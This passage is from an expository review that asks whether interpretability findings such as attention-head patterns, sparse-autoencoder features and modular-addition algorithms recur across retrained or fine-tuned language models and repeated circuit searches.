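In symbols, with $A_h^m(p)$ for the pattern of head $h$ in model $m$ on prompt $p$ and $N$ for the number of retrained models,

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \ne m}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{100}\sum_{p}\cos\!\big(A_h^m(p),\,A_j^n(p)\big).$$

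Because the third step searches the whole layer, the order of the heads makes no difference.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In the model with 8 layers, 8 heads per layer and feed-forward blocks, the average score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the end. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80% of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers widened as models got deeper. Allowing a head to match heads in other layers raised the scores only slightly. Most of the best matches were still in the same layer, though in the middle of the network more of them came from neighbouring layers.

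The profile is harder to interpret because the score has no baseline like the random mixtures that Gurnee and colleagues subtracted. Bali and colleagues also compared the heads within each layer of a single model, and found that they were much alike in the early and late layers and differed most in the middle ones. If all the heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, each will have a close match in any retrained model. A score of 1.0 in layer 1 could therefore mean that the heads there are interchangeable, and the middle layers could score lower partly because their heads are more specialised and so harder to match.

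The raw score can also make heads that do different jobs look similar on short prompts. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the current one. On a three-token prompt, the first token can only attend to itself, so the two patterns agree in one row out of three and their similarity is 0.33. On a 50-token prompt, the similarity would be 0.02. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and they attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of the fall may come from the shrinking share of attention that any two heads must have in common. The score also leaves out what a head copies from the tokens it attends to.

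Unstable heads would matter less if models hardly used them. Bali and colleagues removed each head, measured how much perplexity rose, and correlated the rise with the head's stability within each layer. The correlation tended to become more negative with depth, so in later layers the less stable heads were somewhat more important. Bali and colleagues describe the correlations as small and noisy. A layer with 8 heads gives only eight data points, so a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. The trend is a reason for concern about circuits in deeper layers, but it doesn't establish that the most important heads are the hardest to reproduce.

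Weight decay made a larger difference. This common training technique shrinks every weight slightly at each step, though learning from the data can offset the shrinkage. Bali and colleagues trained one set of models with Adam, a standard training algorithm, and an otherwise identical set with AdamW, which adds weight decay. AdamW clearly increased head stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward blocks, and it left perplexity nearly unchanged. It made little difference to shallow models with feed-forward blocks.

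The researchers suspect that heads become unstable when the weights grow unchecked. In 25 of the 26 architectures, layers with larger query weights (the weights that determine what a head looks for) had less stable heads. Eight of these correlations come from two-layer models, where only the sign is informative because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. The comparison of the two algorithms is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the training directly. It also suggests that the figure of 0.70, which comes from a model trained without weight decay, is too pessimistic for most large language models, since developers usually train them with weight decay.

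The residual stream was more stable across training runs than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues compared residual streams using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which computes how similar a model's activations are for every pair of inputs and measures how well those similarities agree with a second model's. CKA scores and head scores are on different scales, so the size of the gap between them means little. Rotating a model's activations also doesn't change its CKA score, so a high score doesn't mean that an SAE from one model would work on another.

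Some coarser organisation also recurs. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. They disturbed the weights of one head at a time and measured how the model's error on a particular token changed along with its overall error, which gave 16 numbers for each token in its context. When they plotted these numbers in two dimensions, tokens of the same kind, such as word endings or repeated phrases, grouped together. Retraining from three other seeds, with the data in a different order, produced much the same layout. The comparison is mostly by eye and the model is tiny, but the result suggests that the division of labour among heads can recur even when individual heads are hard to match.

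### Two sources of disagreement between features

Comparing SAE features across models is harder than comparing neurons or heads, because each model needs its own SAE, and even two SAEs trained on the same model learn partly different features. Suppose a quarter of the features from model A have a match in model B. That is poor agreement if two SAEs trained on A share 90% of their features, but almost as good as the method allows if they share 30%, as Paulo and Belrose found on Llama 3 8B.

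If the SAEs for both models share a starting point, they can also make the models look more alike than they are. The archetypal SAEs that Brzozowski and Chung examined shared one. A sound experiment would use several model seeds and train several SAEs on each model, all from different starting points. It would then need to compare the rate of agreement between SAEs from different models with the rate between SAEs from the same model.

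In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared the geometric arrangement of features instead of counting matches. They paired SAE features from two models by how similarly the features fire on the same text, then tested, for example, whether two features that are close together in one model are also close in the other. Their measures ignore rotation, so two models can score highly without sharing a set of directions. Features paired by activity scored much higher than features paired at random.

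These scores describe a selected group of features. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and kept only pairs that shared at least one of their top five tokens. For their main results, they also removed cases where several features shared a partner. They acknowledge that filtering raised the scores. The models they compared were related models of different sizes or versions, such as Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, rather than retrained copies. The results therefore support the claim that matching features are arranged similarly in related models, but they don't show what share of features return after retraining.

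### Does a rotation explain the differences?

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did compare retrained copies. McCann took nine versions of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds and applied an SAE from the first to the activations of the others. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse than simply guessing the average activation every time. McCann then looked for the single rotation $R$ that best aligns the two sets of activations,

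$$R = \arg\min_{O}\,\|A_N O - A_1\|,$$

where $A_1$ and $A_N$ hold the two models' activations on the same text and $O$ ranges over rotations and reflections. After this correction, the old SAE captured 85 to 99% of the variation in the other models' activations. McCann concludes that retrained models have the same features in a rotated space.

The individual features support this less well. McCann also compared how strongly each SAE feature fired on the same tokens in two models. The average correlation rose from nearly zero before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. For rounded models, Duan counted anything below 0.5 as damaged. The average feature here falls below that threshold, and only 15 to 51% of features rose above it.

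Good reconstruction is weak evidence that two models share features, for the same reason as in the pruning studies. In a smaller model trained to check brackets, McCann ran the SAE on random noise with the same mean and overall spread as real activations. The SAE captured 94 to 98% of the variation in the noise, nearly as much as the 97 to 99% it captured in another model's rotated activations. It would therefore probably reconstruct any rotated activations well, whether or not they contained the same features.

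Another result points to a problem with the SAEs. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model and found that their decoder directions matched closely even without rotation, with an average best similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. But if the models' spaces differ by a random rotation, as McCann argues, the best similarity should be only about 0.16, which is typical when comparing a direction with about 4,000 random ones in 512 dimensions.

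A shared starting point for the SAEs would explain the contradiction. McCann doesn't state their seeds, but reports training and testing them on 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or about 65,000 tokens. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion. With so little data, SAEs that started from the same directions could easily have stayed close to them. If they did, the near-perfect match isn't evidence about the models, and the firing correlations may come from features that had barely been learned. It is still plausible that a rotation accounts for much of the difference between retrained models, but this needs to be tested with properly trained SAEs.

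Such a test is feasible, at least for small models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that this kind of research is difficult because most models have no published retrainings, and recommends using the few families that have them. *PolyPythias* (2025), the largest such effort, provides ten seeds at each of five model sizes and finds that performance and training are stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Training several SAEs on each of these models could separate the two sources of disagreement.

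### One dictionary for several models

Another way around the matching problem is to train a single dictionary on several models at once. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for four models of about a billion weights each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each dictionary entry is meant to stand for the same property in all four. Training selects the active features using all four models together in about half of the steps, and using one randomly chosen model in the rest.

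The shared dictionary captured 80% of the variation in the models' activations on average, compared with 83% for SAEs trained on each model separately. When the shared dictionary's features were selected separately for each model, the correlation between feature strengths across models was 1.8 times that of separate SAEs whose features were matched after training.

Part of this agreement comes from the training objective, as Ognev and colleagues acknowledge. The loss is lower when each model's feature strengths can reconstruct the activations of the other three, which pushes the encoders to agree. The experiment shows that four quite different models can be given a common description with a small drop in accuracy. It does not show whether the models would produce the same features without that pressure.

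Crosscoders, an earlier kind of joint dictionary, have a related bias. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two language models with different designs, both trained from scratch, and concludes that the standard method overestimates shared structure when the models' activations differ substantially. This is probably because an entry that helps reconstruct both models reduces the error for both, so training favours it over an entry that helps only one.

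*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to reserve 10% of the dictionary for features that must have the same direction in both models and are allowed to fire more often. These features absorb much of what the models share, leaving more room for features found in only one. Counts of shared features from a standard crosscoder are therefore probably too high.

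### Repeated fine-tuning

Few laboratories can afford to retrain a large model from scratch, but many fine-tune an existing one. Interpretability researchers often compare the model before and after fine-tuning and attribute the differences to it. In doing so, they assume that a second run of the same fine-tuning would make much the same changes.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B repeatedly, with different seeds, on examples of function calling, in which a model writes commands for other software. Each run took 29 steps and trained a set of added weights equal in number to 0.37% of the model's parameters.

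All the fine-tuned models start from the same base, so their activations stay close enough to use one set of SAEs for all of them. Sharing the SAEs avoids confusing changes in the model with changes in the SAE. Chen, Le and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base model at layers 14 and 22 and recorded which features in the two layers tend to be strongly active together over 500 prompts. They kept the 10,000 strongest connections between features and measured the distance between two models as 1 minus the Jaccard overlap of their connections.

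The fine-tuned models were at a distance of 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model, and two reruns of the same recipe were 0.034 to 0.038 from each other. This means that fine-tuning replaced about 300 of the 10,000 connections, and two reruns differed in about 185. Because the reruns were more than half as far from each other as from the base, a researcher who studied only one run could easily mistake a chance result of that run for an effect of fine-tuning.

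The same numbers also show considerable agreement between runs. If two runs each change 300 connections but differ from each other in only 185, they share about 70% of their changes. Some overlap would occur by chance, because connections near the cut-off are the easiest to change. Still, runs that changed in unrelated ways would be farther from each other than from the base, by a factor of about 1.4 if the distances behaved like straight-line distances.

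Chen, Le and colleagues call the range of distances between reruns the rerun band. They count a fine-tuned model as outside the band if it is farther from the base model than any two reruns are from each other. The table gives results for three types of fine-tuning: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers; DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers; and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

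| Model and method | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
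| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

SFT has a clear effect on both models. DPO's effect is at the edge of its band regardless of the number of steps, and GRPO's is inside its band, although GRPO improved the model's accuracy on its task. Training may still have changed the model when a result is inside the band, because all the runs may share a change too small to distinguish from the differences between them.

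### Why a few reruns prove so little

The four SFT runs with new seeds all fall far outside the band, and the gap is many times the spread of the distances between reruns. Chen, Le and colleagues prove that, however large the gap, comparing it with the spread from $k$ reruns cannot support a p-value below $1/(k+1)$. The p-value here is the probability of a result at least this extreme if fine-tuning had no effect beyond ordinary variation between runs.

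The argument treats the base model as one more run, so with four reruns there are five interchangeable models. In the results, the base is farther from each of the other four than any of those four are from each other. At most one of the five models can have this property. If models A and B both had it, then for any third model C, A would have to be farther from C than B is, and B farther from C than A is, which is impossible. Since each model is equally likely to have the property, the probability that the base has it by chance is at most 1/5.

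Four runs give six distances between reruns, but these don't help because they all come from the same four runs. With two reruns, the lowest possible p-value is 1/3. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 would take 19 reruns.

Comparing two recipes is more efficient. At 29 steps, all four SFT runs were farther from the base than all four DPO runs. If the recipes made no difference, two groups of four would separate this cleanly, in either direction, with a probability of at most

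$$\frac{2 \cdot 4!\,4!}{8!} = \frac{1}{35},$$

or about 0.03. This result doesn't require treating the base as another run, an assumption that Chen, Le and colleagues acknowledge is artificial because every run starts from the base.

Rebuilding the same set of connections on a different type of graphics processor also changed it about as much as rerunning the fine-tuning did. In an earlier version of their analysis, Chen, Le and colleagues mixed processor types and found that the number of DPO runs outside the band grew from 0 to 2 to 4 with more training. They withdrew this claim after the pattern disappeared when they used only one type.

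A reproducible change in which features are active together also does not necessarily mean that the model computes its answers differently. In a causal test on 4,816 new prompts, the features whose connections had changed had an average effect on the model 12 times that of a matched random set. But when Chen, Le and colleagues tested whether these effects were specific to the fine-tuned model, the result reversed at two of the three numbers of connections they tried, and the test at the third failed a check on the method. They therefore claim that the pattern of activity changed, but do not claim that the mechanism did.

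## Do retrained networks solve a task in the same way?

Two networks may share few neurons, heads or SAE features and yet reach their answers by the same steps. This is easiest to check on small networks that learn a single mathematical task, because researchers can test every possible input and retrain the network many times. The task they have studied most is modular addition, in which sums wrap around to zero at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock.

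### One formula, different frequencies

On a 12-hour clock, 5 + 9 = 2. Suppose a network gives every possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(5+9-c)}{12}\right)$$

and picks the answer with the highest score. If $k = 1$, the angle for $c = 2$ is exactly one full turn, so the score is 1. If $k = 5$, the angle is five full turns and the score is again 1. No other answer scores 1 in either case, so both networks are right.

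Researchers call $k$ the frequency, and it sets the order of the numbers around a circle. At frequency 1 they run 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, while at frequency 5 they run 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7. Two networks with these frequencies have different features but use the same formula. Their highest-scoring wrong answers also differ. These are 1 and 3 at frequency 1, and 7 and 9 at frequency 5, each with a score of 0.87.

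A lead of 0.13 is small, and trained networks usually add up the scores from several frequencies. With frequencies 1 and 5 together, the right answer scores 2 and the next best scores 1.

Networks trained on modular addition learn a nearly random set of frequencies. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained 100,000 networks on addition modulo 91, each from its own seed. Each of the 45 possible frequencies appeared about 10,000 times, or about 4.5 frequencies per network. If networks picked their frequencies independently, two networks would share 0.45 frequencies on average. Comparing their lists of features would show almost no overlap, even though the networks score their answers in the same way.

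Even fixing the seed doesn't fully determine the outcome. Small networks often memorise their training examples, then much later and rather suddenly begin to get new ones right, which researchers call grokking. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that changing the order in which the computer adds numbers, or the device it runs on, can change whether a particular seed groks, but it found no detectable change in the share of seeds that grok.

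### Clock and pizza

The formula gives the final scores but not the steps used to compute them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to compute them. Both begin by placing the inputs $a$ and $b$ on a circle.

The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the two angles. This requires the network to multiply coordinates, because $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$. Attention can do this multiplication.

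The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two points, which takes only addition. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network needs to work out only which line, or slice, the midpoint is closest to. For a modulus $n$, the resulting score is

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{n}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}.$$

The right-hand factor is the clock's score. The left-hand factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. For 5 and 9 on the 12-hour clock, it is 0.5 at frequency 1, so the right answer still scores highest, but by half the margin. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, it is zero. Their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is also the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

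Zhong and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 59. The pizza method works poorly when two numbers are nearly opposite on a circle. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and the nearly opposite pairs differ from one frequency to another, so a network that uses several frequencies can compensate. To expose the weakness, the researchers removed all but one circle from a network whose attention they had forced to be uniform. Its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between $a$ and $b$. A network with ordinary attention showed no such dependence on the difference. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the uniform-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

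When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these two extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and the switch came later in wider networks. A modest change in design can therefore change the algorithm. This is weaker evidence about retraining with a new seed, because they compared designs as well as starting weights.

They also found networks that seemed to use neither algorithm. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12% of deeper ones, passed a strict test for circles. McCracken and colleagues attribute the non-circular shapes to how the analysts plotted them. The analysts had paired directions with different frequencies, which produces a twisted curve, and the circles return when both directions have the same frequency. Other studies regularly find circles, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven that do.

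### Matrices or cosets?

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The rotations of a polygon form a group, and so do the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group:

1. Turn the inputs $a$ and $b$ into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
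2. Multiply the matrices to get $\rho(ab)$, the matrix of the combined operation.
3. Score each answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c = ab$.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the trace is $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/n)$, twice the score in the 12-hour example. Other groups each have a short list of basic sets of matrices, called irreducible representations, which correspond to the frequencies in modular addition.

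Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that every network used this algorithm. The networks learned different representations, however. In 50 networks trained on five-card shuffles, most learned two representations and some learned more. Of the six candidate representations, two were common, three were less common and one never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that networks share a family of circuits but which members each network learns is somewhat arbitrary. They reject strong universality, under which every network would learn the same circuits.

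Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up for shuffles of five and six cards and came to a different conclusion about the steps. In their account, each neuron checks where one card ends up. Suppose one shuffle moves the card in slot 5 to slot $i$, and the next moves the card in slot $j$ to slot 1. Together they move the card from slot 5 to slot 1 exactly when $i = j$. A neuron can test this by adding two numbers:

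| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added for $i$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number added for $j$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero only if the slots agree. The shuffles that send the card from slot 5 to slot 1 form a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks that a smaller group divides a larger one into. The network can identify the combined shuffle from 25 such checks, one for each pair of slots. Other neurons use other cosets, such as the odd and even shuffles. Across 228 networks, most neurons responded almost identically to every shuffle within a coset.

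The two accounts are hard to tell apart from the network's outputs. A five-by-five table of zeros and ones can represent a shuffle of five cards by recording which slot each card moves to. If $\rho$ gives these tables, the trace in Chughtai and colleagues' last step counts the slots on which $ab$ and $c$ agree, and so do the neurons in Stander and colleagues' account. The close fit between the network's scores and the traces, which Chughtai and colleagues offered as evidence, therefore supports both accounts.

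The networks' intermediate steps favour the coset account over the matrix account. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, apart from the trivial case of a single number that marks a shuffle as odd or even. They also replaced each neuron's ReLU with an absolute value, and the networks' average error fell. This improvement is expected if a neuron only needs to signal whether its sum is zero, as in the coset account, but the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

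The question may still be open, since *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes another candidate, the ρ-set circuit. The dispute also shows the limits of retraining as a check. Chughtai and colleagues' measurements were similar across seeds, but more seeds could not have revealed that the measurements fitted another algorithm equally well.

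### One abstract algorithm?

By 2024, researchers had described networks' solutions in terms of clocks, pizzas, matrices and cosets. McCracken and colleagues argue that all networks that learn modular addition use the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The 12-hour clock illustrates the exact theorem. For 5 + 9, the answers 2, 6 and 10 tie for the top score at frequency 3, and 2, 5, 8 and 11 tie at frequency 4. Each of these sets is a coset, and only 2 is in both. Frequencies 1 and 5 produce no ties, but each favours a neighbourhood of answers. The top three are 1, 2 and 3 at frequency 1, and 9, 2 and 7 at frequency 5, and again only 2 is in both. McCracken and colleagues call such a neighbourhood an approximate coset. In their view, every network narrows down the answer by intersecting several approximate cosets, and clocks and pizzas are different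 ways of building them.

One of this argument's two testable claims is that each neuron in the first layer responds to its inputs as a simple wave of a single frequency. McCracken and colleagues tested this by replacing neurons with fitted waves in networks from a wide range of training settings, with ten seeds for each. Accuracy often stayed at 100%, though the later layers of deeper transformers needed additional terms.

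The other is that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus $n$. By an approximate calculation, a network with $\ln n$ random frequencies has at least an even chance of scoring the right answer above all others by about 15% of the maximum score. For $n = 91$ that is 4.5 frequencies, the same as the average in the 100,000 networks. The logarithmic curve also fitted moduli up to several thousand. It does not fit one-layer networks without learned embeddings, which use about $n/2$ frequencies, as earlier theory had found.

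Describing neurons in terms of approximate cosets adds much less. The definition covers any unbroken run of numbers in a frequency's order, with almost no limit on its length. The positive half of a wave is always such a run, so any neuron that responds as a wave "activates on an approximate coset". McCracken and colleagues note in an appendix that all sinusoidal functions satisfy their theorem.

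McCracken and colleagues also use the term flexibly when they weigh evidence. Networks trained with a modulus of 66 were biased toward frequencies that give exact cosets, which they count as strong support for their algorithm. Networks showed no such bias with a modulus of 91, which they count as strong evidence that networks learn the same thing whether or not the modulus is prime. Since they count both results as support, their theory does not predict which one to expect.

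Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue more specifically that clock and pizza networks are alike. They took the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined groups of neurons with the same frequency, before the ReLU. In both networks, two directions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the disc produced by adding two points on a circle. So the hidden layer of the supposed clock network has the pizza geometry. Across hundreds of retrained networks, the two designs also had nearly the same distribution of neurons.

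In a network that receives its two inputs side by side, the neurons needed four directions instead, and the points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same kind of solution, because flattening the torus in the right way gives the disc. But the torus's four coordinates are just the sine and cosine of each input, and any weighted sum of the two input circles is a flattened version of it. Almost any network that has not yet done anything nonlinear would therefore qualify. The criterion does exclude a network that has already added the angles at that stage, as a clock would.

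Retrained networks therefore solve modular addition in partly the same way. Those with learned embeddings converge on a handful of waves whose scores add up in favour of the right answer. The more general description covers more networks by leaving out how they combine their inputs, so it also omits the pizza network's trouble with opposite numbers. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, the pizza network's scores depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, while the clock network's did not. The two networks behave differently in this respect even if their hidden layers share a shape. Extending the description to card shuffles is even more speculative, because McCracken and colleagues did not test the many groups between modular addition and full permutations.

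McCracken and colleagues also tested weight noise on one network, multiplying every weight attached to a group of neurons by a random factor $e^s$. The loss stayed stable until the standard deviation of $s$ reached about 0.225, which is more than the 15% noise of the flash chips in Feng, Ye and colleagues' study. A group contains several neurons that do nearly the same job, so their errors may partly cancel. The test covered one seed and measured only the loss, so it is weak evidence that such circuits tolerate noise.

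### Addition and induction in language models

Language models also use waves to add, though not quite as the toy networks suggest. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B uses a single base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours, rather than, for example, a circle of twelve for months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the neurons involved respond in waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the model works out four hours after 18:00, the neurons with the four shorter periods point strongly towards 22, while those with periods of 50 and 100 barely respond. An analyst who had studied only small networks would rightly look for waves but might look for the wrong periods. These findings come from one trained model, so they do not show whether a retrained Llama would add in the same way.

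Induction heads have the best record of recurring across models. Olsson and colleagues found that they form after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens of training in models of many sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that most induction heads in the Pythia models also appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Models of different sizes cannot share starting weights, so the heads recur despite changes in both size and starting weights. However, all the Pythia models learned from the same data, so it is unclear how much the data contributed.

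Tigges and colleagues then followed a more elaborate circuit. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should prefer "Mary". At the end of training, the 160-million-weight Pythia does this in three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Larger models also use duplicate-token heads for this.
2. S-inhibition heads pass this on, which steers later heads away from "John".
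3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

The heads in these roles changed during training. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, the model's main successor head, which continues sequences such as days of the week, lost that role while a head in another layer took it over. The model's performance held steady throughout.

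Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed by measuring each step's share of the total effect on its target. They removed the heads in a given role and divided the resulting effect by the effect of removing every component that could have influenced the same target. Name-mover and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the output, and the shares for the other steps were generally above 50%. These shares stayed stable to the end of training at 300 billion tokens, in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights.

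The way heads were selected probably raises these shares somewhat, because a head counted at each checkpoint only if it passed a test for its role and removing it hurt performance. Still, the divisor includes all the other components, so a model that had switched to a quite different method should have scored low. The larger limitation is that Tigges and colleagues checked the algorithm on only one simple task, and they say that harder tasks might allow more solutions.

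Comparing successive checkpoints is also an easier test to pass than comparing seeds, because each checkpoint starts from the weights of the last. No published study appears to have traced the name-choosing circuit across language models that differ only in their seed, although Pythia's ten seeds at each size would make this possible. The head-matching scores from retrained models suggest that heads in the middle layers would be the hardest to match, but a circuit can persist without matching heads.

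The most relevant later work is McCann's study of features and rotations across nine Pythia seeds. McCann predicts that tools that work on activations, such as SAEs and steering directions, will carry over to a retrained model better than tools tied to components or weights, once the rotation is corrected for. This prediction is consistent with roles moving between heads. The evidence for the rotation was mixed, and the study does not show that any particular language circuit recurs.

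### What an algorithm lets a reader predict or edit

Stander and colleagues tested their explanation on 128 retrained networks without needing to know each network's particular features, such as which coset each neuron tracked. They say the contributions of the two shuffles have to cancel, so reversing the sign of one should ruin the network's accuracy and reversing both should do no harm. Average accuracy was 0% after they reversed one sign and 100% after they reversed both.

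An algorithm can also support predictions about new inputs. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that Llama's general addition circuit gives reason to expect correct answers to unseen sums, as long as the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit controls the output. But an analyst who knows the algorithm may still not know when the model relies on something else.

Someone who knows only that a network uses the cosine formula can predict that, when damaged, it will tend to confuse the right answer with its neighbours on the circle. They need to know the frequency to predict whether it will answer 5 + 9 with 3 or with 7. In a pizza network, they also need the frequency to work out which pairs are nearly opposite.

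Edits to individual components are the most fragile. Suppose an analyst had disabled head 6 in layer 4 of the small Pythia to stop the model from copying names. This would have made sense at 20 billion tokens of training, but after 30 billion the head no longer had that role. To repeat the edit on a later or retrained model, the analyst would have to rerun the name-mover test to find which heads to disable.

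Heads with the same role can have opposite effects on performance in different models. In the model where researchers first described the name-choosing circuit, copy-suppression heads hurt performance by lowering the score of the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that in the Pythia models, these heads improve performance by lowering the score of the wrong name. Removing them would therefore improve the first model's answers but worsen those of the Pythia models, so anyone editing a model has to measure a head's effect in that model as well as identify its role.

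## How much of a circuit comes from the method used to find it?

The networks in the last section differed from one another, which could explain differences between their circuits. But if an analyst searches the same network twice and gets two different circuits, the difference must come from the search.

### How an automated search works

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks. Each can read whatever the earlier ones have added to the residual stream, which gives 32,491 possible connections if the three inputs of each head count separately. An automated search reduces these to a circuit in five steps:

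1. Collect prompts for the task and pair each with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer.
2. Score each connection on each prompt by activation patching.
3. Average each connection's scores over the prompts.
4. Keep the connections with the highest averages and discard the rest.
5. Test what remains by running the model with normal activations on the kept connections and corrupted ones everywhere else, then comparing its answers with the full model's.

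Exact scoring takes two runs of the model per connection per prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts on GPT-2 small. Researchers therefore often use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each effect from the slope of the output $Y$ at the clean activation:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{corrupt}} - a_{\text{clean}})\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}.$$

Suppose the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$ and the activation $a$ is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. The slope at 2 is 1, so EAP estimates −2. A variant called EAP-IG averages the slope at several points between the clean and corrupted states. Here the slope is 1 for half the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is −1, which is correct.

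A slower method, ACDC, tests connections one at a time. It corrupts a connection and removes it permanently if the model's predictions stay close enough to the original. The order of testing can change which connections remain. If connections A and B supply the same information, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first, but must then keep the other.

### Resampled prompts and changed settings

Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for every connection in GPT-2 small and found that a connection's effect varies from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often about half the mean. When they estimated the scores with EAP instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

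Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise, but a circuit also depends on a cut-off. If the standard deviation of a connection's score equals its mean, an average over 100 prompts is typically off by 10%. That error doesn't matter for a connection far above the cut-off, but it can easily reverse the order of two connections whose scores differ by 5%.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B to see how much the circuits change. They used the name-choosing task from the last section, Greater-Than (naming a year later than the one in the prompt), and subject-verb agreement. In one test, they drew 100 new prompt sets from the original set with replacement, so some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. In other tests, they generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones. They did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts,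 so the table leaves that task out and averages the results for the other two.

| Change between searches | Average Jaccard overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New prompts generated | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.80 | 0.15 |

With verb agreement included, resampling gives an overlap of 0.56 and a circuit error of 0.44, while new prompts give an overlap of 0.79 and a circuit error of 0.30. Two circuits of equal size share 60% of their connections when their overlap is 0.43 and 89% when it is 0.80.

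Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism withstands changes in wording better than sampling noise, but the comparison is doubtful. Resampling a prompt set should change an average about as much as generating a new set of the same size. Resampling also wouldn't explain why the circuit error for Llama-3.2-1B on name-choosing was 0.66 in one test and 0.15 in the other. The tests probably also differed in the size or make-up of their prompt sets.

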